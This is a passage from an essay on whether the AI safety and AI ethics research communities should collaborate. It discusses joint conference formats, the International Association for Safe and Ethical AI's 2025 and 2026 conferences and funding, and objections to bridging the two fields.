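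Roytburg and Miller also want researchers to combine their methods. Interpretability tools from AI safety could help auditors find bias inside a model. Ethics researchers' experience involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

Their plan for conferences includes joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together. That rule could fail to bring safety and fairness researchers together, because a computer scientist and a sociologist who both work on fairness would satisfy it. It would also rule out a safety engineer writing with a fairness engineer, since both are technical.

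They also want mixed panels to review papers, which could backfire. A safety reviewer might reject a bias audit as irrelevant to more capable systems, while an ethics reviewer might object that nobody consulted the people affected. If each reviewer accepts 30% of papers and their judgements are independent, only 9% will satisfy both. Organizers would have to tell reviewers how to judge work outside their field, or mixed papers could become even rarer.

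### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to bring the communities together in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired the steering committee that formed in May 2024, after the Bletchley Park summit, to create it. The association became a non-profit that November and has grown to more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization affiliated with it.

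The first conference took place at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, days before the AI Action Summit (OECD, *Artificial intelligence update and media planner*, 2025). According to ICT4Peace, the speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two prominent critics of AI safety. Kate Crawford, who had called worry about superintelligence a distraction in 2016, discussed sustainability. Margaret Mitchell, who had called it a privilege to ignore active harms, discussed how to develop ethical AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke about existential threats.

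Having them on one programme was an achievement, but they gave separate talks. The tracks ICT4Peace mentions include alignment, interpretability and safety engineering, which are closer to AI safety than to fairness. Its list may be incomplete.

Some sessions did mix the fields. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes a talk by Evi Micha on how developers combine people's ratings when training a model. Micha used social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to show that a standard method violates basic principles. The talk applied ethics researchers' question of whose values count to a technique that safety researchers use. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also moderated a panel on existential risk and who decides when AI is "safe enough".

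Observers had different impressions. An attendee writing in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) thought the conference had mainly attracted people "already committed to AI safety". The attendee was comparing them with opponents of regulation, so the remark is weak evidence of how many ethics researchers came. Riana Pfefferkorn, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, saw "serious engagement with present-day harms" in the safety discussions around the Paris summit.

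The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's Paris headquarters from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. One workshop was on human oversight, a concern of both communities. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* reports that the workshop's organizers wanted to find out what makes oversight effective, for present systems and future AI agents. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists speakers on AI governance and human rights for another session, on human values and social norms, but that sounds more like a separate ethics session.

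In the study they presented at the IASEAI conference, Roytburg and Miller criticized the association's own call for papers for separating the topics into tracks. The proceedings include papers on bias in images and text, fairness in recommendation systems, stealth in frontier models and a treaty to prevent superintelligence. Judging by their titles, most of these papers seem to address only one agenda.

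The two communities therefore seem to have attended the same conferences but mostly in separate sessions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest more demanding formats, such as structured debates and exercises in which both sides try to break the same model. A good measure of success would be whether people who met at the conferences later wrote papers together.

Ethics researchers have some power in the association. Mitchell, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute sit on the council that develops its policies. But much of its money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), lists $1.85 million, and a 2026 page with the same title lists another $1.95 million. Ethics researchers who distrust the institute may not want their names attached to an organization it funds.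 Money from a foundation that also funds fairness work might reassure them.

### The case against bridging

Some objections would apply even if the organizers and funding were ideal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis might weaken. As with the two monitors, if each community independently overlooks 20% of serious faults, both will miss only 4%, but if they adopt the same methods and assumptions, they could both miss the same 20%. Researchers could keep most of the benefit of independence by testing a model separately before they compare results.

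Organizations may also borrow the other side's language to hide that their work hasn't changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh associate this with groups that share a venue without really engaging with each other, but it could also happen in a badly run partnership. NIST's "Bias Effects" group, for example, has a published description that omits discrimination. A safety organization could likewise add a paragraph on fairness to its website and change nothing else. Its partners should check whether its budget and tests have changed.

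Joint campaigns can also weaken a group's demands. Suppose an ethics group wants to ban police from using face recognition, and a safety group will support only a law requiring accuracy tests. If they campaign together for the tests and win, politicians may consider the matter settled. The ethics group might have lost on its own, but it would have kept the ban under discussion.

Some ethics researchers reject the premise of the usual bridging papers, which focus on whose preferences a model should learn. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, researchers writing in a confrontational style question whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target for a model. In this view, choosing raters more fairly only improves a misguided project. Gebru and Émile Torres oppose building AGI at all, so a joint project on making AGI safe would concede too much by accepting that AGI should be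 built. They could more easily support disclosure laws alongside safety researchers who also want to stop AGI.

Safety researchers who expect uncontrollable AI within a few years might object that working with the fairness community takes too long. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint PhD programmes, whose first graduates could arrive too late to help. This is a good objection to slow projects, but a group can sign a letter about audits in an afternoon. Stix and Maas also list urgency as one of two conditions for agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. They add that political opportunities can close, so a safety researcher who expects a crisis soon has more reason to look for allies now.
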